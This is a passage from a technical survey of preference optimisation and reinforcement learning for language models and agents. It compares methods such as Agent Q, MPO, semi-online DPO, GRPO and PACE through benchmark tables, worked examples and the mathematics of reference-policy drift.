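where $\tilde Q$ is the success rate found by the search and $\hat Q$ comes from the ranking. With α = 0.5, an action that succeeded in half its rollouts but ranked top, with $\hat Q$ = 1, would have a value of 0.75. Two actions on the same page form a preference pair if their values differ by more than a threshold. The program stores the probability of each action when the model samples it, which saves keeping a separate reference model in memory.

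| Llama-3-70B on OpenTable | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 18.6% |
| After imitating 600 successful traces | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole traces | 71.8% |
| Or DPO on pairs from the search, success rates only | 75.2% |
| Or DPO on pairs from the search, with rankings (Agent Q) | 81.7% |
| Agent Q, with search during the booking too | 95.4% |

Imitation accounts for 48.6 of the 63.1 points that Agent Q gained without search at booking time. Labelling single steps added 9.9 points over whole-trace DPO, but only 0.9 in a WebShop experiment with a different model. Putta and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to WebShop's shorter tasks, which average 6.8 steps compared with 13.9 for a booking and so leave fewer steps to assign credit to.

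The WebShop agent started at a success rate of 28.6%. Whole-trace DPO raised this to 40.6% according to the paper's text, or 37.5% according to a figure caption. The agent nearly always chose from the first page of search results instead of clicking through to the next. If hardly any sampled attempts turn the page, the agent cannot learn to do so from preference pairs. Adding search at test time to the model without DPO training helped more than the training did, raising the success rate to 48.4%. Training and search together reached 50.5%, compared with a human average of 50.0%.

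OpenTable has no answer key, so GPT-4-V, a model that can read images, judged each attempt from the last screenshot and a summary of the actions. It checked whether the agent had set the date, time and party size, entered the user's details and completed the reservation. The reported success rates appear to depend on this judge too, so a consistent mistake could raise both the training reward and the reported score. Table availability also changes between visits, which breaks the condition of low randomness. A search has to return to earlier pages, but a live website cannot always undo an agent's actions. Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes with emails or payments would be hard to reverse.

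### Contrast without running the environment

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) gets its losing actions without executing anything. At each turn of an expert trace, the current model proposes four actions. The program drops any that match the expert's, for example by calling the same tool with the same arguments, and takes the most probable of the rest as the loser. The expert's action is the winner, and an imitation term keeps its probability from falling. The program also rewrites each pair in several formats so that training does not just teach the model a style.

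In the retail tasks of τ-bench, an agent uses software tools to serve a simulated customer. A 9-billion-parameter model completed 21.7% of these tasks after imitation, 41.4% after Agentic-DPO and 40.0% after GRPO with live rollouts. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, a 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 57.1% to 90.9%. Plain imitation did not include the reformatted copies, so these gains do not measure the effect of contrast alone.

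The result suggests that an agent can learn much of what it needs by comparing its own likely mistakes with an expert's choices. But the method treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. If checking the customer's address and checking the order are equally good first steps, the method trains the model against the one the expert did not choose. It has no result from the environment to correct that label, and it cannot find a better way to do the task than the expert's.

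### Unpaired labels in a game of Werewolf

In some tasks, such as the game Werewolf, a program cannot easily produce two attempts from the same position. Werewolf players try to vote out a few secret werewolves, who kill somebody each night and lie about it by day, and what one player says changes what everyone else does next. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore used KTO, which needs only a verdict on each speech or action. They first fine-tuned models on games that experienced players had annotated with their reasoning. The models then played nine-player games against and alongside a mixture of other models.

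The labels come partly from rules of strategy. The witch, who can poison a player, gets a good label for poisoning a werewolf, and villagers get a bad one for splitting their votes. A speech gets a bad label if the other players then vote the speaker out. GPT-4o also checks whether speeches agree with the facts of the game.

A simpler alternative to these step labels is to mark every action on the winning side good and every action on the losing side bad. For the 14-billion-parameter model, average win rates against a small set of opponents were 54.5% with step labels and 45.8% with win-or-lose labels. The fine-tuned model scored 49.6% before any KTO, so the win-or-lose labels seem to have made it worse. A good player can easily lose when eight others influence the outcome, and its good actions are then marked bad. Step labels avoid that problem, but much of what the model learns from them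 is the designers' own idea of good play.

Training against varied opponents also helped. The same model had an average win rate of 48.3% when trained only against copies of itself, compared with 53.4% when trained with the mixture. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, won an average of 61% of its games against other models, up from 54.6% before KTO. It also won 12 of 20 games against experienced human players. An evenly matched player would win at least that many about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with the model playing as well as these players but does not show that it plays better.

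### Training a planner on an executor's results

Meta Plan Optimization (MPO) trains a model to write only a plan. The group behind IPR introduced the method in *MPO* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2025). For the task of looking at a CD under a desk lamp, a plan might be to go where the CD may be, take it, go to the lamp and switch it on. The plan omits details such as which drawer to open, because the planner cannot observe the room. An unmodified language model, the executor, receives the plan with its instructions and carries out the task.

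GPT-4o first summarises expert traces into plans, people correct them, and an 8-billion-parameter planner learns to imitate the corrected plans. The planner then writes five plans for each training task, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the executor, attempts the task five times with each plan. A plan's score is its average reward over the five attempts. The plans with the highest and lowest scores become the winner and loser for DPO, and tasks whose five plans all score the same are skipped. The loss counts only the plan's tokens, which makes the executor part of the environment from the planner's perspective.

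This makes every label depend on the executor. Suppose the task is to clean a spatula and put it on the dining table, and the planner writes three plans:

- Plan A: check every drawer and countertop in turn until you find a spatula, wash it at the sink and put it on the table.
- Plan B: go to where a spatula may be, take it, wash it at the sink and put it on the table.
- Plan C: take the spatula from the fridge, wash it at the sink and put it on the table.

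The spatula is in a drawer, so plan A would always work if the executor followed it, and plan C contains a mistake. Two executors might succeed this often:

| Plan | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With plan A, the weak executor forgets which drawers it has opened and runs out of turns. With plan C, it finds the fridge empty, looks elsewhere and succeeds once by luck. Its results make B the winner and A the loser, so training lowers the probability of A, which is a sound plan, and leaves C, the mistaken one, out of the pair. With the strong executor, A wins and C loses. Both sets of labels correctly identify the plan that helped that executor most, but the planner learns what suits the executor as well as what suits the task.

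Five attempts per plan is also a small sample. If five plans were equally good and each succeeded half the time, they would all get the same score in fewer than 1% of cases. In the rest, the program would pick a winner and a loser based on chance differences, because MPO sets no minimum difference between their scores.

Even so, plans that one executor had ranked helped several others. The table gives average rewards on the unseen tasks.

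| Executor | Environment | No plan | Plans after imitation | Plans after MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ScienceWorld | 42.2 | 45.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 28.4 | 43.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 38.8 | 37.4 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 75.4 | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | ScienceWorld | 56.0 | 59.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 |

Plans learned by imitation alone slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's performance, but preference training made the plans helpful. For GPT-4o on ALFWorld, most of the benefit came from having any plan, and preference training added only 3 solved tasks out of 134. Preference training made a much clearer difference on ScienceWorld.

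Xiong and colleagues gave the plans to Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, did worse with a plan than without one, and the researchers think it could not follow the instructions well enough. If that model had supplied the labels, it might have marked down plans that every larger model could use. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, gained less than the medium-sized ones, probably because it already planned well.

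One example shows how the plans improved. The planner trained by imitation produced a plan to go to a side table, and the executor kept trying to find one. After preference training, the plan was to go to where the first pillow might be, and the executor began checking places one by one. The vaguer plan was better because the planner had no information about what was in the room.

### An executor that is still learning

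Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, train both the planner and the executor. The planner is a 14-billion-parameter language model. The executor is a much simpler agent that learns by PPO to act in CrafText, a simulated world where players gather materials and craft tools. The executor receives the plan one step at a time, decides when to move to the next step, and earns a reward only for completing the whole plan. The researchers then run it on ten plans across 50 random starts and use the success rates to choose preference pairs for training the planner with DPO. The improved planner ranks the plans for the next cycle.

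Fifty runs make the labels far less noisy than MPO's five. For a plan that works half the time, the standard error is 0.07 instead of 0.22. The labels still depend on the executor, however, and here the executor is changing as well. Early in training, a plan can score well because the agent learns it quickly. Volovikova and colleagues see this as an advantage because DPO prioritises plans the agent can learn early, which amounts to an automatic curriculum. They say the other plans are ranked lower, not marked as incorrect. But if the agent rarely practises a harder plan, it may never become good enough for that plan to score well.

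Success rates remained low. On single-goal instructions, which the agent had trained on, the full system succeeded 35% of the time after one cycle and 45% after two. Without DPO, the success rate after two cycles was 39%. An agent with human-written plans succeeded between 56% and 65% of the time. The test is strict, because an agent fails if it achieves anything the instruction did not ask for.

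Another comparison gave each version the same amount of agent training. On new combinations of familiar goals, the version with DPO succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 11% when the planner was kept fixed and 10% when low-reward plans were only filtered out. Adapting the planner with DPO therefore seems to provide a benefit that longer agent training does not, though the system still failed on most new combinations.

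Volovikova and colleagues report that GRPO was less effective than DPO for training the planner. They suggest that GRPO is more sensitive to differences in the size of rewards between instructions, whereas DPO needs only the order of two plans. This explanation is surprising because GRPO compares samples for the same prompt and its usual form rescales their rewards. The system's executor also usually failed on all but the simplest tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about planners that work with a capable executor.

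A poor score can come from a plan that leaves out a necessary step or from an agent that has not yet learned to carry out a step in the plan. Volovikova and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which is the cause when training stalls. One way to find out would be to run the same plans with a stronger agent, as in the spatula example, but in CrafText they would first have to train one.

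## How fresh the samples must be, and how the method compares with policy-gradient training

During a round, the policy trains on the same samples even though every training step changes it. Suppose that on problems like Natalia's, a model stops too early in 30% of its attempts and makes an arithmetic slip in 5%. Its sampled failures contain six early stops for every slip. Training soon cuts early stops to 2%, and slips rise to 10% because more attempts reach the final addition. A fresh batch of failures would contain five slips for every early stop, but the stored batch still contains six early stops for every slip.

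The old pairs therefore correct a mistake the model has almost stopped making, and include few examples of the mistake it now makes most often. Each pair also has less effect as the model learns to separate the preferred response from the rejected one. New samples solve both problems but take time to generate, so it matters how often training needs them.

### How often to refresh the samples

Lanchantin and colleagues trained with two copies of the model, a trainer whose weights change and a generator that writes the samples. They copied the trainer's weights to the generator after every $s$ updates. Training is online when $s = 1$, with every batch coming from the current model, and offline when $s = \infty$, with every sample coming from the starting model. Values in between make it semi-online. Their semi-online runs used $s = 5$, 10 and 100, whereas a round in the GSM8K work of Pang and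 colleagues lasted up to 5,000 updates.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the training data were more than 250,000 mathematics problems with answer keys from the NuminaMath collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
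| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO (online) | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Offline training gained 6.3 points on MATH-500, a little over half of what online DPO gained. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates ($s$ = 100) closed the gap. On the larger NuminaMath test, the difference between offline training and $s$ = 100 is about four times its standard error. The four methods with fresher samples are within 1.7 points of one another on MATH-500, about one standard error, which is too small a difference to rank them. The standard errors account for sampling 50 solutions per problem, but not for variation between training runs.

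In the mathematics experiments, the semi-online and online DPO runs also refreshed the reference policy, while the offline run kept it fixed. Part of their advantage could therefore come from the reference. The chat experiments separate the two, because all of the DPO runs kept the reference fixed. For these, the researchers trained the same model on 1,000 user prompts and formed pairs from the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results were:

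| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 10 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 5 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO (online) | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples alone raised the AlpacaEval score by at least 19 points. The paper prints the AlpacaEval figures under an Arena-Hard heading in one table and under the correct heading in another. On Arena-Hard, a model trained on samples refreshed every 10 updates scored 7 points below online DPO, but the gap was under 1 point with an older version of GPT-4 as the judge.

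Training on the chat data was unstable when the model got new samples only every 100 updates. One pass over the 1,000 prompts takes about 32 updates, so the model would have trained on the same samples three times before getting new ones. In the mathematics runs, 100 updates covered 6,400 problems, a small part of the training set. The interval that works seems to depend on how often training repeats a prompt as well as how fast the model changes.

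A longer interval is useful because the generator can produce all the samples for the next $s$ updates in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this would suit agents, whose rollouts can be slow, because the trainer could keep working while the rollouts finish.

Training on fresh samples did not preserve abilities that the training tasks left out. Online training on chat alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave the highest AlpacaEval score, 78.8, but left MATH-500 at 33.3. Mixing both kinds of prompt in every batch gave scores of 57.3 on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

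### Shrinking responses and falling entropy

In online DPO on mathematics with a fixed reference policy, responses became extremely short and the score on held-out problems fell. Early in training, most responses were either very short or very long, and the short ones were more often correct, so favouring correct traces also favoured short ones. Runs that refreshed the reference stayed stable and their responses gradually grew longer, although a moving reference also lets changes accumulate. In the chat experiments, responses grew longer for a different reason. The reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so the researchers adjusted the reward for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

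Online training also made the model's output less varied. The usual measure is the entropy of the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and two with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20. On mathematics, average entropy fell sharply in all the runs except offline DPO. That exception may not be real, because the offline measurement used text from the starting model. The fall was smaller on chat.

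When traces are less varied, fewer problems have both a right and a wrong answer to contrast. Lanchantin and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the training objective, at several strengths, but could not keep entropy stable. Adding the likelihood term from Pang and colleagues' loss made no difference to entropy.

### The GRPO objective

In a group of $G$ traces whose rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $d$, GRPO gives trace $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

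$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{d}$$

Each token also has a ratio, which compares its probability now with its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the model that wrote the samples:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, give the full objective, to which each token contributes

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}$$

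Training maximises the average of these contributions, taken first over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each trace, then over the $G$ traces in the group, and finally over all the sampled groups.

The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful trace no longer increases the objective once the token is 20% more probable than when the model sampled it. In a failed trace, lowering a token's probability stops increasing the objective once the token is 20% less probable. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. The last term estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is usually an older model than $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$.

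Suppose the model writes four traces for the Natalia problem and only the first ends in 72, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct trace has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong trace has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the positive weight on the correct trace equals the combined negative weight on the three wrong ones.

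Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ changes this balance. Each token in a 40-token correct trace gets a push of 1.73/40 = 0.043, while each token in a 200-token wrong trace gets only 0.003. Yari and Koto object that this favours short correct answers and barely penalises long wrong ones. Lanchantin and colleagues found the length-normalised version less stable and did not use it in the GRPO runs reported above.

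### What GRPO shares with DPO

The GRPO update for a prompt is itself a contrast between right and wrong traces. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards, and leaving aside the length and KL terms, the first update on a fresh group is exactly

$$g = d\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$$

where $\bar g_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct traces and $\bar g_-$ is the same average over the wrong ones. In the example, that is 0.433 times the difference between the correct trace's gradient and the average of the three others.

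Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, write the same objective as a sum over every pair of one correct and one wrong trace. The example has three such pairs, each with a weight of 0.433/3 = 0.144. DPO could use these pairs too. If it averaged its loss over all three, each pair would start with a factor of β/2, and the first gradient step would follow

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$$

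So when both the samples and the reference policy are fresh, DPO and GRPO initially move the model in the same direction and differ only in step size. This makes it less surprising that online DPO and GRPO performed so similarly in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. They also found that using DPO on all the pairs in a group, or combining that loss with GRPO's, made no substantial difference compared with using one random pair.

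Neither method learns from a group whose traces all get the same reward. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ traces is uniform in this way with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 32% for four traces at a 25% success rate. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples replacements.

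### Where they differ

After the first step, DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows. GRPO's weight depends on the rewards in the group and changes only when the generator samples a new group. A group of eight with one success has a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean reward but do not divide by the standard deviation, $d$. Their weights are $d^2$, or 0.11 and 0.25, so hard problems have relatively less influence than in standard GRPO. DPO with one random pair per problem gives both groups the same initial weight.

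In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) uses this dependence on the group to prove that the two objectives are not equivalent. The advantages of the correct trace and any wrong one differ by 2.31 in the group of four, but would differ by 2 if the group contained only those two traces. The contrast between the same two traces therefore depends on the others in the group, and no rewriting of the DPO loss can reproduce that.

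The DPO loss makes no assumption about which model wrote a trace, while GRPO has to correct for the age of its samples through the ratio $w$. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the usual proof for this correction covers advantages for single steps, whereas GRPO gives one advantage to a whole trace. They therefore ran GRPO only online, so their results don't show how well it would do with an interval of 100.

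Yari and Koto report a benefit from adding a DPO-style term to GRPO. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, with and without the term. It changed GSM8K accuracy by at most 0.2 points but added 1.9 to 4.1 points on the harder LiveMathBench. Their rewards also covered the format of the answer and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, so they could distinguish answers within a group by more than correctness. This may be why the extra term helped here but not in the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues.

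### How many samples to draw for each problem

The smallest possible group has two traces. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO works because it contrasts right answers with wrong ones, so it does not need the accurate estimate of average reward that a large group provides. With two traces, the advantages are +1 and −1 if one is right and the other wrong, and zero otherwise. Over many pairs, a correct trace gets an average weight of $1-p$ and a wrong one gets $-p$. This is the same as subtracting the true success rate $p$ from the reward, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

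In tests on mathematics with three models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, training with groups of two samples kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, using 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. The small loss was fairly consistent, with groups of two scoring lower in 19 of the 25 comparisons of average accuracy. One of the largest gaps was on AMC 2023, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% with groups of two and 69.7% with groups of 16.

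Small groups may work poorly on hard problems. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a group of 16 contains both a success and a failure 56% of the time, but a group of two does so only 9.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues reply that the total number of samples matters more than group size. Eight groups of two, spread over training, have a 55% chance of including at least one group with both a success and a failure, and the later groups come from a model that should have improved. This argument assumes equal sampling budgets, but the runs with groups of two drew only an eighth as many samples.

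Bay and Yearick calculate how many samples a group needs for its average update to reach 95% of the size it would have with unlimited samples. A problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 samples, and one with a 5% success rate needs 69. At the common group size of eight, the harder problem gets only 54% of the full update. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example in which eight attempts at a hard question all fail while an easier question gets more attempts than it needs. This supports varying the number of attempts by difficulty.

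The benefit of larger groups often levels off. Lanchantin and colleagues found that GRPO scored 55.7% on MATH-500 with 4 samples per problem, 58.1% with 8 and 57.6% with 12. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), final accuracy on a programming test was between 15.3% and 15.6% with 8, 12 or 16 samples.

*F-GRPO* (2026) also measures whether Qwen2.5-7B can solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts, and averages the results over several mathematics tests.

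| Samples per group | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 36.2 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 38.4 | 39.2 |
| Solved within 256 attempts | 75.0 | 71.1 | 64.1 | 67.5 | 70.1 |

Larger groups made single attempts more accurate, but groups of eight most reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The model trained with groups of two kept the widest range, probably because it changed least. Most of its groups contained no contrast to learn from.

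### Repairing failures instead of sampling more

A large sampling budget may also bring in worse training data. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue this about iterative DPO in *Mining or Synthesis?* and propose an alternative called PACE. Suppose a verifier accepts every good trace and 5% of bad ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, 4.8% of the accepted traces are bad, but if it solves the problem 2% of the time, 71% are. Drawing 16 samples instead of 2 adds more of these hard problems to the training set, because the model is more likely to produce at least one trace that the verifier accepts.

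Human experts checked accepted responses and judged 28% of them to be false positives on problems where it took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected response. The share rose to 35% where it took three or four attempts, and to 49% where it took five to eight.

PACE draws only two samples. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are right, the program skips the problem. If both are wrong, the model receives one of its failed attempts and the correct answer, and must find the error and write a correction. The program then removes the final answer from the correction and has the model continue from the reasoning alone. If the model reaches the correct answer again, the correction becomes the winner and the failed attempt the loser.

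The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, where $N$ is the number of samples per problem in ordinary iterative DPO.

| Model | None | $N$ = 2 | $N$ = 4 | $N$ = 8 | $N$ = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

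PACE matched or came close to the results with 16 samples in about a fifth to a quarter of the processing time. Most of that saving comes from drawing fewer samples, since ordinary DPO with two samples was about as fast as PACE and scored only 0.5 to 0.9 points lower. Drawing more samples did improve accuracy in one experiment on a 0.6-billion-parameter model without extended reasoning, where it rose steadily from 33.7% with 2 samples to 36.3% with 16, while PACE scored 34.1%.

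Rao and colleagues also argue that learning from rare successes forces the policy to move further. If a correct trace turns up once in $N$ samples, raising the success rate to η requires a KL divergence of at least roughly

$$\eta \ln N - H(\eta)$$

where $H(\eta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability η. Raising a success rate of one in 16 to one in two would cost about 0.69. On the MATH-500 problems, however, they measured divergences of only 0.0031 for $N$ = 2, 0.0071 for $N$ = 16 and 0.0029 for PACE.

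The ranking of these figures fits the argument, but their size makes them weak evidence of harmful drift. A divergence of 0.0029 over whole traces could change a success rate by at most about 4 percentage points, yet PACE raised the Llama model's MATH-500 score by 7.6 points. The figures are therefore probably averages per token, or distances from a more recent model than the starting one. The run with 16 samples also had three times as many training pairs as the run with two, which could have moved the policy further by itself. When the researchers gave every method 5,000 pairs, ordinary DPO scored 21.3% to 21.4% whatever $N$ was, and PACE scored 21.9%.

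Another experiment replaced 20% of the answers in the key with "0". With 16 samples, the model produced a trace matching the false answer for 28.1% of the corrupted problems, compared with 4.3% for two samples and 4.9% for PACE. After four rounds, accuracy was 20.4% for PACE, 19.1% for 16 samples and 12.7% for two. Avoiding false winners was evidently not enough to ensure high accuracy, since the two-sample run matched false answers least often but had the lowest accuracy.

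PACE needs the correct answer to write its repairs, much as STaR does for rationalisation, but an agent that learns only whether it has completed a task has no such answer. Giving the model the answer without the failed attempt lowered average accuracy from 22.2% to 18.0%, and training the model to imitate the repairs without contrast lowered accuracy to 11.0%.

### Where developers now use each method

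Bay and Yearick call GRPO "the workhorse of current verifiable reasoning training", and reinforcement learning is central to published accounts of large open-weight models. DeepSeek-AI used GRPO for *DeepSeek-R1*. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes its successor, which went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on text and images together.

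Research notes titled *Kimi K3* list three stages after pretraining for the next model in the series. The developers fine-tuned the model, used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialists for different domains and levels of effort, and combined them through on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own traces and learns from the token probabilities its teachers assign to them, so its training data stay fresh too. These accounts show how much the developers rely on reinforcement learning, but do not show that they used GRPO for every model or gave up preference optimisation.

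Iterative preference optimisation is used mostly in smaller projects, such as the 7-billion-parameter proof rewriter and the CrafText planner, for which DPO worked better than GRPO. Rao and colleagues recommend it where computing resources are limited. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DPO trains on only two traces per problem at each step, which takes less memory than training on a whole group.

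## Using earlier policies as references, and the drift that follows

If the reference policy stays fixed at the starting model $M_0$, the KL penalty applies to the total change since training began. Most iterative methods, including Pang and colleagues' method, instead reset the reference to the latest model at the start of each round. The penalty then applies only to the current round's changes, so both improvements and side effects can accumulate over many rounds.

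### How small steps add up

Suppose every round reaches the best policy for its own KL-penalised goal. The formula for $\pi^*$ then applies once per round, with the previous model as the reference:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Substituting each round's result into the next multiplies the exponentials, so after $T$ rounds

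$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/T}\right)$$

$T$ rounds at strength $\beta$ therefore lead to the same policy as one round at strength $\beta/T$ from the original model. For example, ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty keeps each step small but does not limit $T/\beta$, which grows with every round.

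With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows this for a prompt that the starting model answers correctly 20% of the time, with β = 1.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, fixed reference | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Success rate, reference reset each round | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
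| KL divergence from the previous model, with resets | – | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence from the starting model, with resets | – | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.27 |

The success rate stays at 0.40 when the reference is fixed, because every round has the same best policy, but it keeps rising when the reference is reset. The divergences of the four steps sum to only 0.36, yet the final model's divergence from the starting model is 1.27. A developer who logged only the divergence from the current reference would miss most of this drift.

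In this example the divergence from the starting model cannot exceed ln(1/0.20) = 1.61. A policy reaches this limit when it writes only correct traces, in the same relative proportions as the starting model, and solving the task requires no further divergence.

These formulas describe real training only loosely. When the labels come from an answer key, the DPO loss has no finite optimum, so the success rate would not stay at exactly 0.40 even with a fixed reference.

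Real training also changes things that the reward does not measure. Suppose 10% of a model's traces contain some stock phrase, and in each round the phrase is by chance slightly more common among the winners, so training multiplies its odds by $e^{0.3}$. After four rounds, 27% of the traces contain it. A fixed reference would penalise the whole shift from 10%, more heavily each round, while a reference that is reset every round penalises only the small shift made in that round.

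### Where variety is lost

The exact update does not reduce variety among correct traces. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both correct, both probabilities get the same multiplier, so their ratio stays the same:

$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{t+1}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Suppose 15% of a model's traces for the Natalia problem add half of 48 to 48, and another 5% multiply 48 by 1.5. Four exact rounds at β = 1 raise these shares to 70% and 23%, so the ratio stays three to one. But Wu and colleagues found that outputs became less varied over repeated rounds, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that entropy fell during online training. The exact update with right-or-wrong rewards cannot explain this loss of variety. There are three other likely causes.

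Finite sampling is one cause of drift. There is a 66% chance that none of eight sampled traces multiplies by 1.5. When none does, all the winners use the other method, and training makes only that method more likely. Multiplying by 1.5 then becomes even rarer in the next round's samples.

Another reason for the drift is that a round usually takes too few gradient steps to solve the KL-penalised objective exactly. The common method appears in about three times as many pairs, so at first training pushes it up about three times as hard. The exact solution would restore the original ratio.

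The third cause is graded preferences, which reduce variety even with exact updates. If a judge scores one good answer 1.0 and another 0.9, each round multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. Over four rounds, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.5 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.1. Good answers often get different scores from a judge or a measure such as proof length, whereas an answer key scores them equally.

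### Why a reset may be better than a weaker penalty

Resets may be useful even though a fixed reference at β = 0.25 has the same best policy as four rounds with resets at β = 1. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, argue that how training reaches that policy matters. They prove that policy-gradient training can push the probability of the best response close to zero even while the expected reward is rising. The proof covers training with no KL penalty and with a penalty towards a fixed starting model. In their example, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, and training uses exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

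A smaller example shows how this can begin. Suppose a model gives the best response (reward 1) 17% of the time, a good response (reward 0.9) 70% of the time and a useless one (reward 0) 13% of the time. The average reward is 0.80. If each response has its own adjustable score, a gradient step changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This gives +0.034 for the best response, +0.070 for the good one and −0.104 for the useless one. The good response's reward is only half as far above the average as the best one's, but its score rises twice as much because the model writes it about four times as often. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the average reward is higher, but the best response is slightly less likely.

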